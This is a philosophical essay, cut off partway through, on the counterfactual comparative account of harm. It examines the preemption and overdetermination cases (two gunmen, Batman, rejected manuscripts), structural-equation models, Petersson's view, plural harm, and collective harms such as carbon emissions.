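# Preemption and Overdetermination as Objections to Counterfactual Accounts of Harm

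## The counterfactual account of harm and the cases against it

Harm is a basic concept in ethics, medicine and law. Doctors who take the Hippocratic Oath promise to do none, and John Stuart Mill held that a society may coerce a member only to prevent harm to others. *Some Acts Really Harm*, a paper in *Utilitas*, cites both to show how much moral thinking depends on identifying harmful acts. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, found more than 25 references to harm in the European Union's proposal for an AI act, and a remark from the European Commission that stakeholders wanted the term defined.

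On the most widely held definition, an event harms you if you would have been better off without it. This is the counterfactual comparative account of harm, or CCA. It is counterfactual because it concerns what would have happened otherwise, and comparative because the harm is the difference between that and what did happen. Wingårdh (2026), in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, calls accounts of this kind dominant.

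The CCA has trouble with cases in which something else would have caused the same damage anyway. Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Without one shot, he would still have died from the other, so neither shot left him worse off than he would otherwise have been, and on the CCA neither harmed him. The same problem arises with a backup cause, which did not produce the damage but would have done so had the actual cause been absent. If an assassin kills a man whom his partner would otherwise have killed, the man would have died either way, so on the CCA the assassin does not harm him.

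### What the definition means

Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, give the CCA in its usual form: an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had that event not occurred. Several of these words have technical meanings.

"Event" covers more than human acts. A boulder that rolls down a hill and breaks your leg harms you just as much whether or not somebody pushed it. The example is Ben Bradley's, and Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, endorses his lesson that the pusher's intentions affect how much he is to blame but not how much harm you suffered. The CCA is therefore not an account of wrongdoing, and someone who concludes that neither gunman harmed the man can still call them both murderers.

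The harm in question is overall harm, which takes into account all of an event's effects on a person. In the standard example, surgery harms a patient in one respect by cutting her open, which philosophers call pro tanto harm, but benefits her overall if it saves her life. Hanna, building on Bradley, calculates overall harm by weighing the bad things an event contains or brings about and the good things it prevents against the good things it contains or brings about and the bad things it prevents. In a painless killing, nearly all the harm comes from preventing the good life the victim would have had. If there is a backup cause, that loss no longer counts, because the victim would have lost those years anyway.

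"Better off" refers to well-being, or how well a life goes for the person living it. The CCA includes no theory of well-being, so philosophers can accept it whether they think well-being depends only on pleasure and pain or on getting what you want. The cases against it need to assume only that the victim had a life worth living ahead of him.

Hanna follows David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker in reading "would have been" in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. "Had the gunman not fired, the man would have lived" is true if the man lives in the world that most resembles ours among those where the gunman does not fire. To apply the CCA, we then compare how the person fares in the actual world with how she fares in that nearest world.

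The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the standard reading of Lewis's view of what makes a world near, on which one holds the past fixed until just before the event, makes the smallest change that removes the event, and lets things run on from there. This rules out what Lewis called backtracking, where one reasons from the absence of an event to a different past. The CCA's verdicts depend on this rule. If the two gunmen belonged to one conspiracy, somebody might argue that had the first not fired, the conspirators must have called off the killing, so the second would not have fired either and the man would have lived. By that reasoning the first shot did harm him. Lewis's rule blocks this argument, since the conspiracy lies in the past and stays as it was. Hanna points out that Lewis allowed backtracking in some contexts, so the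 rule does not completely exclude the argument. Carlson and colleagues exclude it by stipulating that the gunmen in their version of the case act independently.

In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman says the counterfactual account is attractive because it is intuitive, has explanatory power, and avoids objections that trouble other accounts. Its explanatory power is easiest to see in cases where nothing unpleasant happens to the victim. Somebody who dies in her sleep feels no pain, but death may be the worst thing that ever happens to her, because she loses the years she would have had. A man whose savings vanish without his noticing has lost what he would have bought with them. In Hanna's example, a friend is bringing a patient a drug she needs to survive, but a thief steals it on the way and she dies. The thief never touched her, but she would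 have lived had he left the drug alone. The account explains all three harms and measures each by the difference between the victim's actual well-being and what it would otherwise have been.

Rival accounts do not reach these results as easily. If harm meant becoming worse off than before, locking away a chronically ill man's medicine would not harm him as long as he stayed just as ill. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg compare the CCA with the causal account, on which an event harms a person by causing her to be in a bad state. A defender of that account has to say which bad state a dead person is in. Johansson and Risberg do not think this settles the matter in the CCA's favor, since in their view both accounts face counterexamples that appear to refute them.

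### Structural equations

Arguments about preemption depend on exactly what would have happened under exactly which change, and structural equations keep track of this better than English sentences do. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock 2011) traces the method to Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s and credits its present form to the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

A single gunman needs only two variables. Let X = 1 if he fires and X = 0 if he does not. Let D = 1 if the man he aims at dies and D = 0 if the man survives. The model has one equation:

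D = X

Halpern and Hitchcock compare the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language, in which the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and never the reverse. If the gunman fires, the man dies, but if a poisoner kills the man instead, D becomes 1 and no gun goes off. The equation thus contains two statements about what would happen, one for each value of X, and it stays true whether or not anyone fires. What did happen is specified separately, here by X = 1.

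To compute what would have happened without the shot, we set X to 0, keep every other equation unchanged, and solve for the remaining variables. Pearl calls this step a surgical intervention. It serves the same purpose as Lewis's smallest change, since it removes the event and leaves its past in place. With X = 0, the equation gives D = 0, so the man survives.

That shows that the death depended on the shot. Lawyers know this as the but-for test: the injury would not have occurred but for the act. Harm needs one thing more, a measure of how good each outcome is for the person. Beckers and colleagues assign every outcome a utility between 0 and 1. Let survival have utility 1 and death utility 0. Their translation of the CCA then has three conditions:

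- X has the value x, and the outcome is o;
- had X had some other value x′, the outcome would have been o′;
- the utility of o is lower than the utility of o′.

In the lone gunman case, x is firing, o is death, x′ is not firing and o′ is survival. All three conditions hold, so the shot harms the man.

The translation differs from the original CCA in one respect. Beckers and colleagues ask only whether *some* other value of X would have led to a better outcome, whereas the original CCA compares the outcome with what would have happened instead. The two tests can disagree only when X has more than two values. If the gunman could also have thrown a grenade into the crowd, and would have done so had he not fired, the translated test can still compare firing with going home, but the original must compare it with throwing the grenade. Much of the later dispute about harm concerns which alternative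 to use in the comparison. The cases in this section avoid the issue by giving each event only two values.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Carlson and colleagues call the case of the two gunmen Two Shooters. X and Y fire at Z simultaneously, each shot would have killed him by itself, and he dies. In the equation, "or" yields 1 when at least one of its terms is 1:

D = X or Y

In the actual case, X = 1, Y = 1 and D = 1. If X is set to 0, Y is still 1, so D is still 1. The same holds if Y is set to 0 instead. Death has the same utility either way, so the third condition fails for each shot, and the CCA implies that neither shooting harmed Z. Z lives only if both variables are set to 0. This structure is simultaneous overdetermination, in which two or more causes, each sufficient alone, produce the damage together.

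A small change to the equation shows how strange the result is. Halpern and Hitchcock contrast a forest that burns if lightning strikes *or* an arsonist drops a match with one that burns only if both happen. Similarly, if each bullet is too weak to kill Z alone but the two together are fatal, then D = X and Y. Setting either variable to 0 now saves Z. So on the CCA, each gunman harms Z if both bullets are needed to kill him, but not if either bullet alone would kill him.

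In preemption, only one cause does the damage, and in doing so it stops a backup cause from doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia tells the story of two assassins, A and B, who have agreed that one or the other will shoot a dictator. Both take aim. A pulls her trigger, B sees it and holds his fire, and the dictator dies of A's bullet. Here B's action depends on A's:

B = not A

D = A or B

In fact, A = 1, B = 0 and D = 1. If A were 0, B would be 1, so D would still be 1. The CCA therefore implies that A's shot did not harm the dictator. Such cases are called early preemption because the backup process is cut off before the main one finishes, and here the backup never starts.

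In Bradley's case against the CCA, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him had he still been alive. A first model, D = H or C, with H for the heart attack, C for the cannonball and D for Batman's death, fails to distinguish this case from Two Shooters, whose equation has the same form. Both gunmen killed Z, but Batman was already dead when the cannonball hit him.

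Halpern and Hitchcock discuss the same difficulty in a well-known example about two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. To tell this apart from a simultaneous hit, a model needs a variable whose value depends on which of the two did the work. They compare it to evidence in court, where a lawyer might show that the bullet entered from the left because that is the side on which her opponent's client was standing. For Batman, Beckers and colleagues add two such variables. S = 1 if he dies of the heart attack, and K = 1 if the cannonball kills him:

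S = H

K = C and not S

D = S or K

Under the middle equation, the cannonball kills Batman only if his heart has not already stopped. In fact H = 1 and C = 1, so S = 1, K = 0 and D = 1. If H is set to 0, then S = 0, the cannonball kills him (K = 1), and D is still 1. The CCA therefore implies that the heart attack did not harm him. This is a case of late preemption, in which the backup process is already under way and fails only because the main process reaches the outcome first.

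| Case | Equations | What happened | Without the event in question | Verdict of the CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone gunman | D = X | X = 1, D = 1 | X = 0, so D = 0 | The shot harmed him |
| Two Shooters (simultaneous overdetermination) | D = X or Y | X = 1, Y = 1, D = 1 | X = 0, Y = 1, so D = 1 (likewise for Y) | Neither shot harmed Z |
| Assassin and partner (early preemption) | B = not A; D = A or B | A = 1, B = 0, D = 1 | A = 0, so B = 1 and D = 1 | A's shot did not harm the dictator |
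| Batman (late preemption) | S = H; K = C and not S; D = S or K | H = 1, C = 1, S = 1, K = 0, D = 1 | H = 0, so S = 0, K = 1 and D = 1 | The heart attack did not harm Batman |

The extra variables S and K do not change the CCA's verdict. They matter to what killed Batman, but the CCA compares only how he ended up with how he would have ended up, regardless of the route from cause to outcome. Unlike the CCA, definitions that use this route can treat Batman differently from Z.

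The difference between early and late preemption also matters because, as Lewis noticed, dependence can be restored step by step in the early case. Suppose A's bullet is halfway to the dictator and B has already decided not to fire. If the bullet were removed at that moment, without backtracking to a world where A never fired, the dictator would live. So his death depends on the bullet's flight, and the bullet's flight depends on A's pulling the trigger, even though his death does not depend on A's pulling the trigger. Lewis defined causation as a chain of such steps, so A counts as a cause.

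Applied to the same facts, the CCA gives a peculiar result. The bullet's flight harmed the dictator, since he would have been better off without it, but A's act of firing the bullet did not harm him. This weakens the complaint that on the CCA nothing harmful happens in such cases, but only by attributing the harm to an event half a second after the assassin's act instead of to the act itself.

Late preemption has no such halfway point. If Batman's heart had not stopped, even after the heart attack had begun, the cannonball would have killed him. The cannonball is the backup for every link in the process. Likewise, in Two Shooters, Y's bullet is the backup for every stage of X's shot.

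### How much the cases prove

On the CCA, the heart attack harmed Batman slightly if the extra millisecond he would otherwise have lived was worth anything. Hanna observes that the heart attack was also overall harmful on the CCA if it hurt more than the cannonball would have, and that it may have been a benefit if it hurt less. These refinements do little to answer the objection, which is that the heart attack killed him. Counting the harm as a lost millisecond and slightly worse pain fails to reflect that almost as badly as calling the heart attack harmless.

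One reply to preemption cases has some appeal for causation but doesn't help with harm. If Suzy had not thrown, a different rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Someone could insist that this would have been a different shattering, and that the actual one therefore did depend on Suzy. Lewis resisted this idea because it creates too many causes. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, for example, then eating dinner would become a cause of the victim's death. The reply doesn't help with harm because the CCA compares levels of well-being, and Batman is no better off for dying a numerically different death. In that sense, preemption is a harder problem for a theory of harm than for a theory of causation.

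Philosophers disagree about how clear the intuitions are. Carlson and colleagues think it more intuitive that each gunman in Two Shooters harms Z. Lewis, writing about causation, thought that simultaneous overdetermination drew no clear judgments and so made a poor test of a theory. If he was right, an objector does better to lead with preemption, where one of the two causes plainly did the killing. Most of the literature seems to rely on such cases. The heart attack and the cannonball both fail the but-for test, but critics object only to the heart attack's failure.

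The rarity of such cases does not help the CCA either. Lewis thought it relatively rare for an effect to be overdetermined by its causes, and Wingårdh argues that objections that counterfactual accounts get "certain special cases wrong" have limited force. That is a reasonable view about how much confidence to lose in a useful theory. But the CCA is a claim about what harm is, stated with "if and only if", so it must hold in unusual cases too.

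### From causation to harm

The problem came to the theory of harm from the theory of causation. In 1973 Lewis proposed that causes are events that make a difference, but he recognized that causation could not be defined as simple dependence, because a preempting assassin causes a death that would have happened without her. Derek Parfit brought the problem into ethics in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with the case of X and Y, and suggested that people can harm someone together when neither does so alone. Jeff McMahan raised a similar problem with a case from the charge of the Light Brigade, which Fred Feldman was discussing by 1991, and McMahan returned to the subject in 2002. Alastair Norcross (2005) described a case in which the killer and the backup are the same man, a coach who chokes a philosopher and would otherwise have dismembered him. Bradley (2012) introduced the Batman case, called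 the problem very serious, and advised moral theorists to stop appealing to harm.

Beckers and colleagues think the CCA fails for the same reason that the but-for test failed as a definition of causation. They exaggerate slightly in calling the but-for test's failure universally accepted, since the Stanford Encyclopedia cites a dissenter, Robert Northcott. The larger gap is in the step from causation to harm. To infer that the heart attack harmed Batman because it caused his death, we must assume that causing a person's death is enough to harm them, and a defender of the CCA may deny this. On her view, harm depends on the difference an event made to how well a life went, whereas causation concerns how the death came about.

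### Three claims that cannot all hold

The dispute comes down to three claims, each of which sounds right when applied to Two Shooters or to the assassin with a partner:

- Some single act harmed the victim.
- An act harms a person only if she would have been better off but for that act.
- No single act is such that the victim would have been better off but for it.

The three claims are jointly inconsistent, though any two of them are consistent. If some act harmed the victim, and harm requires but-for dependence, then at least one act must pass the but-for test, but none does. The same reasoning applies to the Batman case if "act" is replaced with "event".

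The list includes only half of the CCA. The account also implies that an event harms a person *whenever* she would have been better off without it. Overdetermination and preemption don't challenge this half, but it seems to count failures to benefit people as harms. In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, Klocksiem (2012) treats this as a separate objection, one of five he tries to answer.

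Those who define harming as causing something bad do not require but-for dependence. On this view, if the heart attack caused Batman's death, it does not matter what the cannonball would have done. Two formal definitions written with AI systems in mind also reject the simple but-for requirement, but they still define harm by comparison. Jonathan Richens and colleagues follow an act's effects along chosen causal paths, while Beckers and colleagues use a definition of actual causation that allows the backup cause to be held at its actual value.

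Other philosophers still treat harm as comparative but change what the act is compared with. Immerman compares it with the agent's doing nothing. Thieme argues in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* that only certain alternatives are relevant to how an act affects someone's interests, and that the CCA goes wrong by applying one criterion to every act. Depending on how one reads "but for", these proposals either replace the dependence requirement or deny that every act fails it. Klocksiem, who holds that the counterfactuals themselves shift with context, is closer to the second position. A new comparison is most promising when the killer himself would otherwise have killed the victim another way. It achieves less in Two Shooters, since Y's bullet would have killed Z even if X had stayed at home all day. Carlson and colleagues note that Hanna, Immerman and McMahan all suggest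 that a successful repair will need to recognize harm done by several events together.

That idea, plural harm, is one of the responses that give up the claim that some single act harmed the victim. Feit, its best-known defender, agrees that neither X's shot nor Y's harmed Z, but holds that the two shootings together did. His view keeps the CCA unchanged for single events and extends it to groups of events. Petersson thinks that even this extension is a mistake. He holds that the CCA needs no repair and that its verdict about the two gunmen is correct.

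## The view that no single act harms the victim

A defender of the CCA can resolve the inconsistency by denying that any single act harmed the victim. Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, also denies that the acts together harmed the victim. He holds that harming someone essentially involves making a difference for the worse to that person. Neither shot in Two Shooters makes such a difference to Z, and Petersson argues that the two together don't either.

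The case for this view starts from the intuition that made the CCA attractive, which Bradley expressed as "harms make a difference, in a negative way, to the person harmed." If a bystander stopped X's bullet but not Y's, Z would be no better off, so it makes some sense to say that X's bullet took nothing from him. The same test, whether the victim would have been better off without the act, explains how a thief harms a patient by stealing her medicine. Anyone who drops the test for the gunmen needs another explanation of how the thief harms the patient. Petersson thinks that applying the test everywhere is less of a problem than it seems, because most of what we want to say against the gunmen does not depend on calling their acts harmful.

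### The rejected paper

Petersson sets out his argument with an invented *Journal of Over-Determination*, which rejects a manuscript if either of its two reviewers recommends rejection. Both recommend rejecting his. If only one had done so, the paper would still have been rejected, and he assumes that the frustration of being rejected despite a favorable review would have outweighed the comfort of receiving one. He would therefore have been no better off, so on the CCA neither recommendation harms him.

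Parfit and Feit would reply that the two recommendations harm him together, because he would have been better off had neither occurred. Petersson objects that this makes the wrong comparison. There are four possibilities:

| Who recommends rejection | What the journal does | Is the author better off than he actually is? |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers (the actual case) | Rejects | – |
| Only reviewer 1 | Rejects | No |
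| Only reviewer 2 | Rejects | No |
| Neither reviewer | Accepts | Yes |

The pair of recommendations occurs only if both reviewers recommend rejection. To find out what would have happened without the pair, we look at the nearest possible world where at least one reviewer does not recommend rejection. The example troubles the CCA only if each reviewer would have recommended rejection even if the other had not. This means that a world where only one reviewer recommends rejection is nearer than any world where neither does. So without the pair, one reviewer would still have recommended rejection, and the journal would still have rejected the paper. The CCA therefore implies that the pair of recommendations does not harm the victim, just as it implies that neither recommendation does individually.

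Petersson concludes that anyone who calls the pair harmful must give up the requirement that harm make a difference. But overdetermination is a problem only because of that requirement.

The reasoning is valid on Lewis's account of counterfactuals, but it does not settle which comparison matters. Feit asks what would have happened if *none* of the events had occurred, and that question has a clear answer in the bottom row. He can say that several events together make a difference when things would have gone differently if none of them had occurred. For a single event, "it did not occur" and "none of them occurred" are equivalent, so the CCA alone does not determine how to extend it to groups. Petersson does show that the extension is optional, and that anyone committed to difference-making in his strict sense should reject it.

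He also tries to explain why so many people find plural harm natural. Michael McDermott observed that when we ask what would have happened had two unrelated events not both occurred, we readily imagine that neither did. We then lose sight of the case as described, in which one of them was bound to occur. The word "together" may also mislead us by suggesting accomplices who would each have stayed at home without the other, and a pair like that does make a difference. Feit compares plural harm to four people carrying a boat, but they coordinate what they do and each person's effort usually matters, whereas there is no coordination between a heart attack and a cannonball. The two reviewers form the smallest *actual* group whose absence would have saved the paper, and Petersson suspects that people confuse this with both being needed for its rejection.

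### Wrong acts that harm nobody

Both gunmen may have acted wrongly without harming Z, since each intended to kill. Petersson, following Bradley, mentions theories on which an act is wrong because a virtuous person would not do it, or because it breaks a moral restriction that holds regardless of the results. X's shot may also have been wrong because it raised Z's risk of dying, if X could not be sure that Y would fire and hit. The explanation from risk fails if X knew for certain that Y's shot would kill Z, but the explanation from intention still applies.

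Petersson keeps part of Parfit's view. He accepts that an act can be wrong because it belongs to the smallest group of acts whose absence would have left someone better off, but he denies that the group's harmfulness explains why. He appeals instead to what each act actually set in motion. X's shot sent a lethal bullet toward Z, whatever Y did. Petersson concedes that philosophers still have to explain what it is for a single event to tend toward a result, if the tendency is not statistical.

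Blame is a separate issue. Christopher Kutz has named the principle that seems to excuse the gunmen, on which a person is accountable for a harm only if what he did made a difference to its occurrence. The Indiana University article *Who Is Responsible* explains that this principle would let criminals escape all blame by recruiting one more accomplice than the crime required, since nobody's contribution would then be necessary. Kutz drops the principle for collective acts and asks only whether each person intended to take part. Petersson thinks this goes too far. He requires causal involvement in the outcome, but not that the involvement make a difference. Lewis's later theory of causation allows for this, since reviewer 1's report affected the wording of the rejection letter and so helped cause the rejection in the exact form it took, even though different wording would not have helped the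 author. Talbert disagrees with both Kutz and Petersson insofar as they are concerned with outcomes, because he thinks neither outcomes nor causal links to them make anyone blameworthy. A defender of the CCA can accept any of these views, because none of them ties blame to the but-for test.

Much the same is true of defensive force. If a guard could save Z only by injuring both gunmen, hardly anyone would tell her to hold back because each gunman's shot would be harmless on its own. In *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm*, Christie argues that people can be liable to such force even if they are not causally responsible.

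Compensation is harder to separate from harm, since it is supposed to make up for a loss. Here the law sometimes fits the CCA. In *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, Barry and Øverland cite the legal theorist Michael Moore for evidence that courts release some people from liability even though their acts were enough to cause the damage, for instance when the other sufficient cause was a natural event. These exceptions do not include cases with two culpable gunmen.

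### When there is nobody to blame

These explanations of wrongness and blame don't apply to Batman's case, because nobody acts wrongly when a man has a heart attack. Petersson says that an event can be bad without being harmful if it belongs to the smallest set of events whose absence would have left someone better off. Both the heart attack and the cannonball meet this condition, and each tended to kill Batman, so the proposal treats them alike. Critics of the CCA, however, object only to its verdict on the heart attack. Petersson could separate the two by adding that only the heart attack caused the death, since he expects any reasonable theory of causation to handle preemption. But then the heart attack is bad because it caused Batman's death, which is close to what his opponents meant by calling it harmful.

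A better answer may be that some event in these cases does count as harmful under the CCA. Petersson would have been better off had the journal not rejected his paper, so the rejection harmed him, although neither recommendation did. Likewise, Z's death harmed Z. For Batman, this works only if "his death" refers to an event that the cannonball could have caused instead. If it refers specifically to his death from heart failure, he would still have died a millisecond later without it.

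That answer conflicts with a principle that Rabenberg (2015) finds very plausible in *Harm*, that harming someone just is causing her to be harmed. If X's shot helped cause Z's death, as Petersson is willing to allow, and the death harmed Z, then on this principle X harmed Z. Petersson therefore has to reject the principle and hold that a person can cause a harmful event without doing harm. The CCA already had this consequence in the case of the assassin with a partner, where it implies that the bullet's flight harmed the dictator but the act of firing it did not.

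### Greenhouse gases and overdetermined harm

Drivers do not intend to cause droughts, so intention cannot explain why they should drive less. Barry and Øverland call someone an overdeterminer of harm if her conduct makes no apparent difference to whether the harm occurs, but is of a type that causes the harm because many people engage in it. This definition is broader than simultaneous overdetermination because it includes cases like driving, where no single car's exhaust would be sufficient for the harm.

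Individual emissions may not fit the description. John Nolt calculated that the average American's emissions will be responsible for the deaths or suffering of two future people. He divided the total harm from American emissions by the number of Americans, but Barry and Øverland point out that the total might have been the same if any one American had emitted nothing. John Broome thinks it very likely that the roughly 800 tonnes an average adult in a rich country emits in a lifetime make some difference. Even if he is right, that adult will also play a part in many harms that would have occurred anyway, and Barry and Øverland are concerned with those harms.

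In Barry and Øverland's test case, Robinson drowns when 51 people shovel garden waste into the lake around his island, though 40 loads would have been enough. Tom, one of the 51, knows that Robinson will drown whatever he does. A skeptic says that Tom has no reason to hold back, and that we feel otherwise only because we associate such acts with harm or doubt that anyone could be so certain. Barry and Øverland do not claim to refute the skeptic, but they think his position faces a problem. If a rescuer could save Robinson by imposing a burden on the shovelers, it seems that she could impose a greater burden on them than on an uninvolved bystander, which is hard to explain if they had no duty to refrain.

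A Kantian might ask whether Tom could will that everyone act as he does. The answer depends on how Tom describes his act. If everyone shovels waste into the lake, Robinson drowns, but nobody suffers if everyone does so only when it makes no difference.

Shelly Kagan appeals to expected consequences. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. A shopper who knows nothing about the day's sales has about one chance in 25 of triggering an order, and each order leads to the deaths of 25 chickens, so the expected number of deaths from her purchase is one. The argument depends on her ignorance, because if she and the other customers know that the day's total is 67, they know that the butcher would have ordered 50 with or without any one of them. Kagan accepts that the argument then gives her no reason to refrain from buying.

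Barry and Øverland therefore replace the chance of making a difference with the chance of being among the conditions that bring the outcome about. If the loads go in one after another, the first 40 flood the island and the last 11 play no part. If Tom doesn't know his place in the order, his chance of being among the 40 is 40/51, or about 78 percent. His reason to refrain grows with this probability and with the severity of the outcome. It weakens as more people join in, and if a single load were enough to drown Robinson, Tom's chance would drop to 1/51. If all 51 instead shovel at the same moment and from the same distance, every load contributes to the flood, though about 22 percent of each is redundant. Tom is then certain to be one of the actual conditions, however large the crowd. The same seems to be true of each of the two gunmen.

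The reason against shoveling is weaker than the reason against drowning Robinson single-handed. If Robinson is going to drown anyway, Tom may shovel his waste into the lake when that is the only way to save another person's life. He may not do this if Robinson would otherwise live. Helping a neighbor tidy her garden does not justify it in either case. When nobody can establish whose loads did the damage, Barry and Øverland would generally have all the shovelers share the cost of compensation equally, because each wrongly risked being among those who caused it.

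The objections come from *Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019), which discusses a later version of the argument in Barry and Øverland's book *Responding to Global Poverty*. One objection concerns people who know that their acts will play no part. The last 17 of the 67 chicken buyers know that the first 50 have already triggered both orders, so under the theory they have no reason to refrain. If only 24 people buy chickens, nobody has a reason to refrain. Yet buying factory-farmed meat or voting for an evil politician can seem objectionable even in such cases. This does not seem to be a serious problem for the theory. Barry and Øverland see no reason for Tom to hold back if Robinson has already drowned when he arrives with his waste, and most people would probably agree. If the vote still seems wrong, that may be because of what it expresses.

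The paper also argues that the benefits of an act will too easily outweigh a small probability of its being among the actual conditions. A more damaging objection is that it is unclear why being among them should matter at all. If Tom makes no difference to whether Robinson dies, then on a counterfactual account Tom does not harm him, and a group can act wrongly without each member doing so. Barry and Øverland could answer that Tom alters the details of the death, perhaps by making it come some minutes sooner. The paper suggests that this answer probably does not extend to the climate. It gives the example of Mary, who drives her SUV around the desert for fun. On generous assumptions, her exhaust makes a drought infinitesimally hotter and countless people very slightly thirstier, which seems too small a difference to explain what is wrong with the drive.

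On the CCA, both of these would be ordinary harms. Tom harms Robinson if he deprives him of some minutes of worthwhile life, and Mary harms each of those people very slightly, in amounts that might add up. The objection is strongest when Tom's waste helps to raise the water but Robinson loses nothing by it. In that case, a defender of the CCA needs to say that causal involvement matters morally in its own right. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, had already held that such acts belong together because each is causally related to the harm in some way other than contributing marginally to it. *Whose Fault Is It?* (2023) likewise proposes a broader notion of causal contribution for harms that nobody coordinates.

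According to another approach, in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, people who knowingly produce avoidable emissions belong to a group that harms others, and should leave it by cutting those emissions. Petersson cannot easily make this claim because, by the reasoning of the rejected paper, the nearest alternative to all the world's emitters emitting is probably one in which all but one of them did, and the climate would have been much the same.

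### Doing without the concept of harm

In 2012, Bradley drew the more radical conclusion that the concept of harm is a jumble of notions and that ethics should replace it with clearer ones.

Bradley's argument rests on seven conditions for a theory of harm, which Rabenberg discusses. The theory should fit our judgments about cases and say what all harms have in common. It should apply to different sorts of beings, leave open what well-being consists in, and not assume that harming is wrong. It should also make harm worth caring about, both when we plan our own lives and when we set moral limits on how people may treat each other. The counterfactual comparative account (CCA) meets many of these conditions, but it gives the wrong verdicts about preemption and seems to count mere failures to benefit as harms. Rival accounts give wrong verdicts too. If being harmed meant being in a bad state,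 a brain injury that left a genius with average intelligence might not harm her, since average intelligence is not a bad state. Bradley took the failure of every available account as a reason to give up the concept of harm.

That inference depends on how strictly one reads the list of conditions. Rabenberg treats them as guidelines. He also wonders how a theory could make harm the object of anything stronger than a defeasible moral reason without assuming that harming is wrong. If the conditions conflict, the reason no theory meets them all may be a flaw in the list.

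Work on carbon emissions gives some idea of what ethics would be like without a theory of harm. Barry and Øverland decline to choose between accounts of harm. They describe the harms of climate change as severe shortfalls in health, civic status or standard of living, and can still discuss duties, defensive force and compensation. But they assume that doing harm is much harder to justify than failing to prevent it. A philosopher who gave up the word "harm" would have to state this principle separately for death, injury, poverty and every other kind of loss, or find a general term for them all, which would bring back the problem of definition.

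Public rules would be harder to rewrite without the word "harm". "Do no harm" covers injuries that nobody has thought to list, and Mill's principle uses the same word to limit the state's power. *Some Acts Really Harm* urges moral theorists to keep relying on the standard account, though it targets Norcross, not Bradley. Mill's principle still faces a difficulty if the word is kept, because on the CCA the police prevent no harm if they stop X but not Y. A general law against shooting people does prevent harm, because it can stop both.

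Critics object that the CCA does not fit the moral importance that ethics usually gives to harm, and this objection also raises some doubt about Petersson's position. Feit replied in 2019 that harm should play a more limited role than philosophers tend to think, but *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that his reply fails. If intention, risk and causal involvement explain why the two gunmen act wrongly, they may also explain why a lone gunman does, and the CCA's notion of harm would then add little to the explanation. The Robinson cases suggest one use for it, since whether Tom may shovel waste into the lake to save a stranger's life depends on whether Robinson would otherwise have lived.

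## The view that the acts harm the victim together

In a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* on mistakes in moral arithmetic, Parfit suggests that the two gunmen harm their victim together. One of these mistakes is to ignore the effects of what several people do together. Anyone who sets aside Petersson's objection and asks what would have happened if neither gunman had fired must still explain why those two acts are the ones to remove.

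Considering several acts together can wrongly include acts that had nothing to do with the death. Suppose Fred Astaire is dancing near the shooting. If X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently, the victim would have lived, so the three of them seem to harm him together. To exclude Astaire, Parfit added that the group that harms a person is the smallest group whose members could have spared that person the harm by all acting differently. X and Y could have spared the victim without Astaire, so the smallest group does not include him.

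Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft defending act consequentialism, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. But the draft is about which acts are right, and it could be correct about that even if several acts can harm someone together. Feit developed the idea that acts can harm together into a theory of harm in 2015.

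Feit's theory is about events rather than people, so it also covers heart attacks and cannonballs. He calls several events taken together a plurality, which is neither a set nor a larger object with the events as its parts. Carlson and colleagues compare this to pearls that together form a circle, although no single pearl does. A single event counts as a plurality of one.

Feit at first kept Parfit's word "smallest", which causes a problem. If Z once stubbed his toe, that single event is a smaller group than the two shots, and he would have been better off without it too. Johansson and Risberg suggested comparing a group only with groups that share a member with it. A simpler solution is to compare a group only with its own subgroups.

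### The Minimal Plurality Account

Carlson and colleagues call the simpler version the Minimal Plurality Account. On this account, a group of events harms a person if and only if:

- she would have been better off had none of the events in the group occurred; and
- the group contains no smaller group such that she would have been better off had none of the events in that smaller group occurred.

The table applies the account to Two Shooters. In place of Astaire, Carlson and colleagues have a blackbird singing nearby.

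| Events removed | What happens to Z | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's shot | Y's bullet kills him | Fails | – |
| Y's shot | X's bullet kills him | Fails | – |
| X's shot and the song | Y's bullet kills him | Fails | – |
| Both shots | He lives | Holds | Holds |
| Both shots and the song | He lives | Holds | Fails, because removing the two shots is enough |

Only the pair of shots meets both conditions, so the two shots harm Z together and the blackbird plays no part. A single event trivially meets the second condition, so the account is equivalent to the CCA in such cases.

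This view also accounts for the harm in the Batman case. Batman would have lived only if neither the heart attack nor the cannonball had occurred, so the two harm him together.

A case by Brian Talbot shows what "minimal" means here. Machine 1 can kill Abel by itself, whereas machine 2 and a man named Barry can kill him only if both fire. All three fire. Talbot objected that Barry does not belong to the smallest group needed to kill Abel, though it still seems wrong for him to shoot. But the account defines the group by whose absence would have saved Abel, not by who was able to kill him. Jedenheim Edling (2021), in *A new principle of plural harm*, points out that Abel would have lived if neither machine 1 nor Barry had fired, and that removing just one of them would not have saved him. Barry and machine 1 therefore harm Abel together.

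### Three Shooters and General Plural Harm

Feit thought that a minimal account left something out. In Three Shooters, X, Y and U fire at Z at the same moment. Any two of the shots would have killed him, but one alone would not even have injured him, so at least two shots must be removed for him to live. On the Minimal Plurality Account, each pair of shots therefore harms him, but the three shots together do not, because they include a pair whose removal would have saved him. The account excludes the group that included the blackbird for the same reason.

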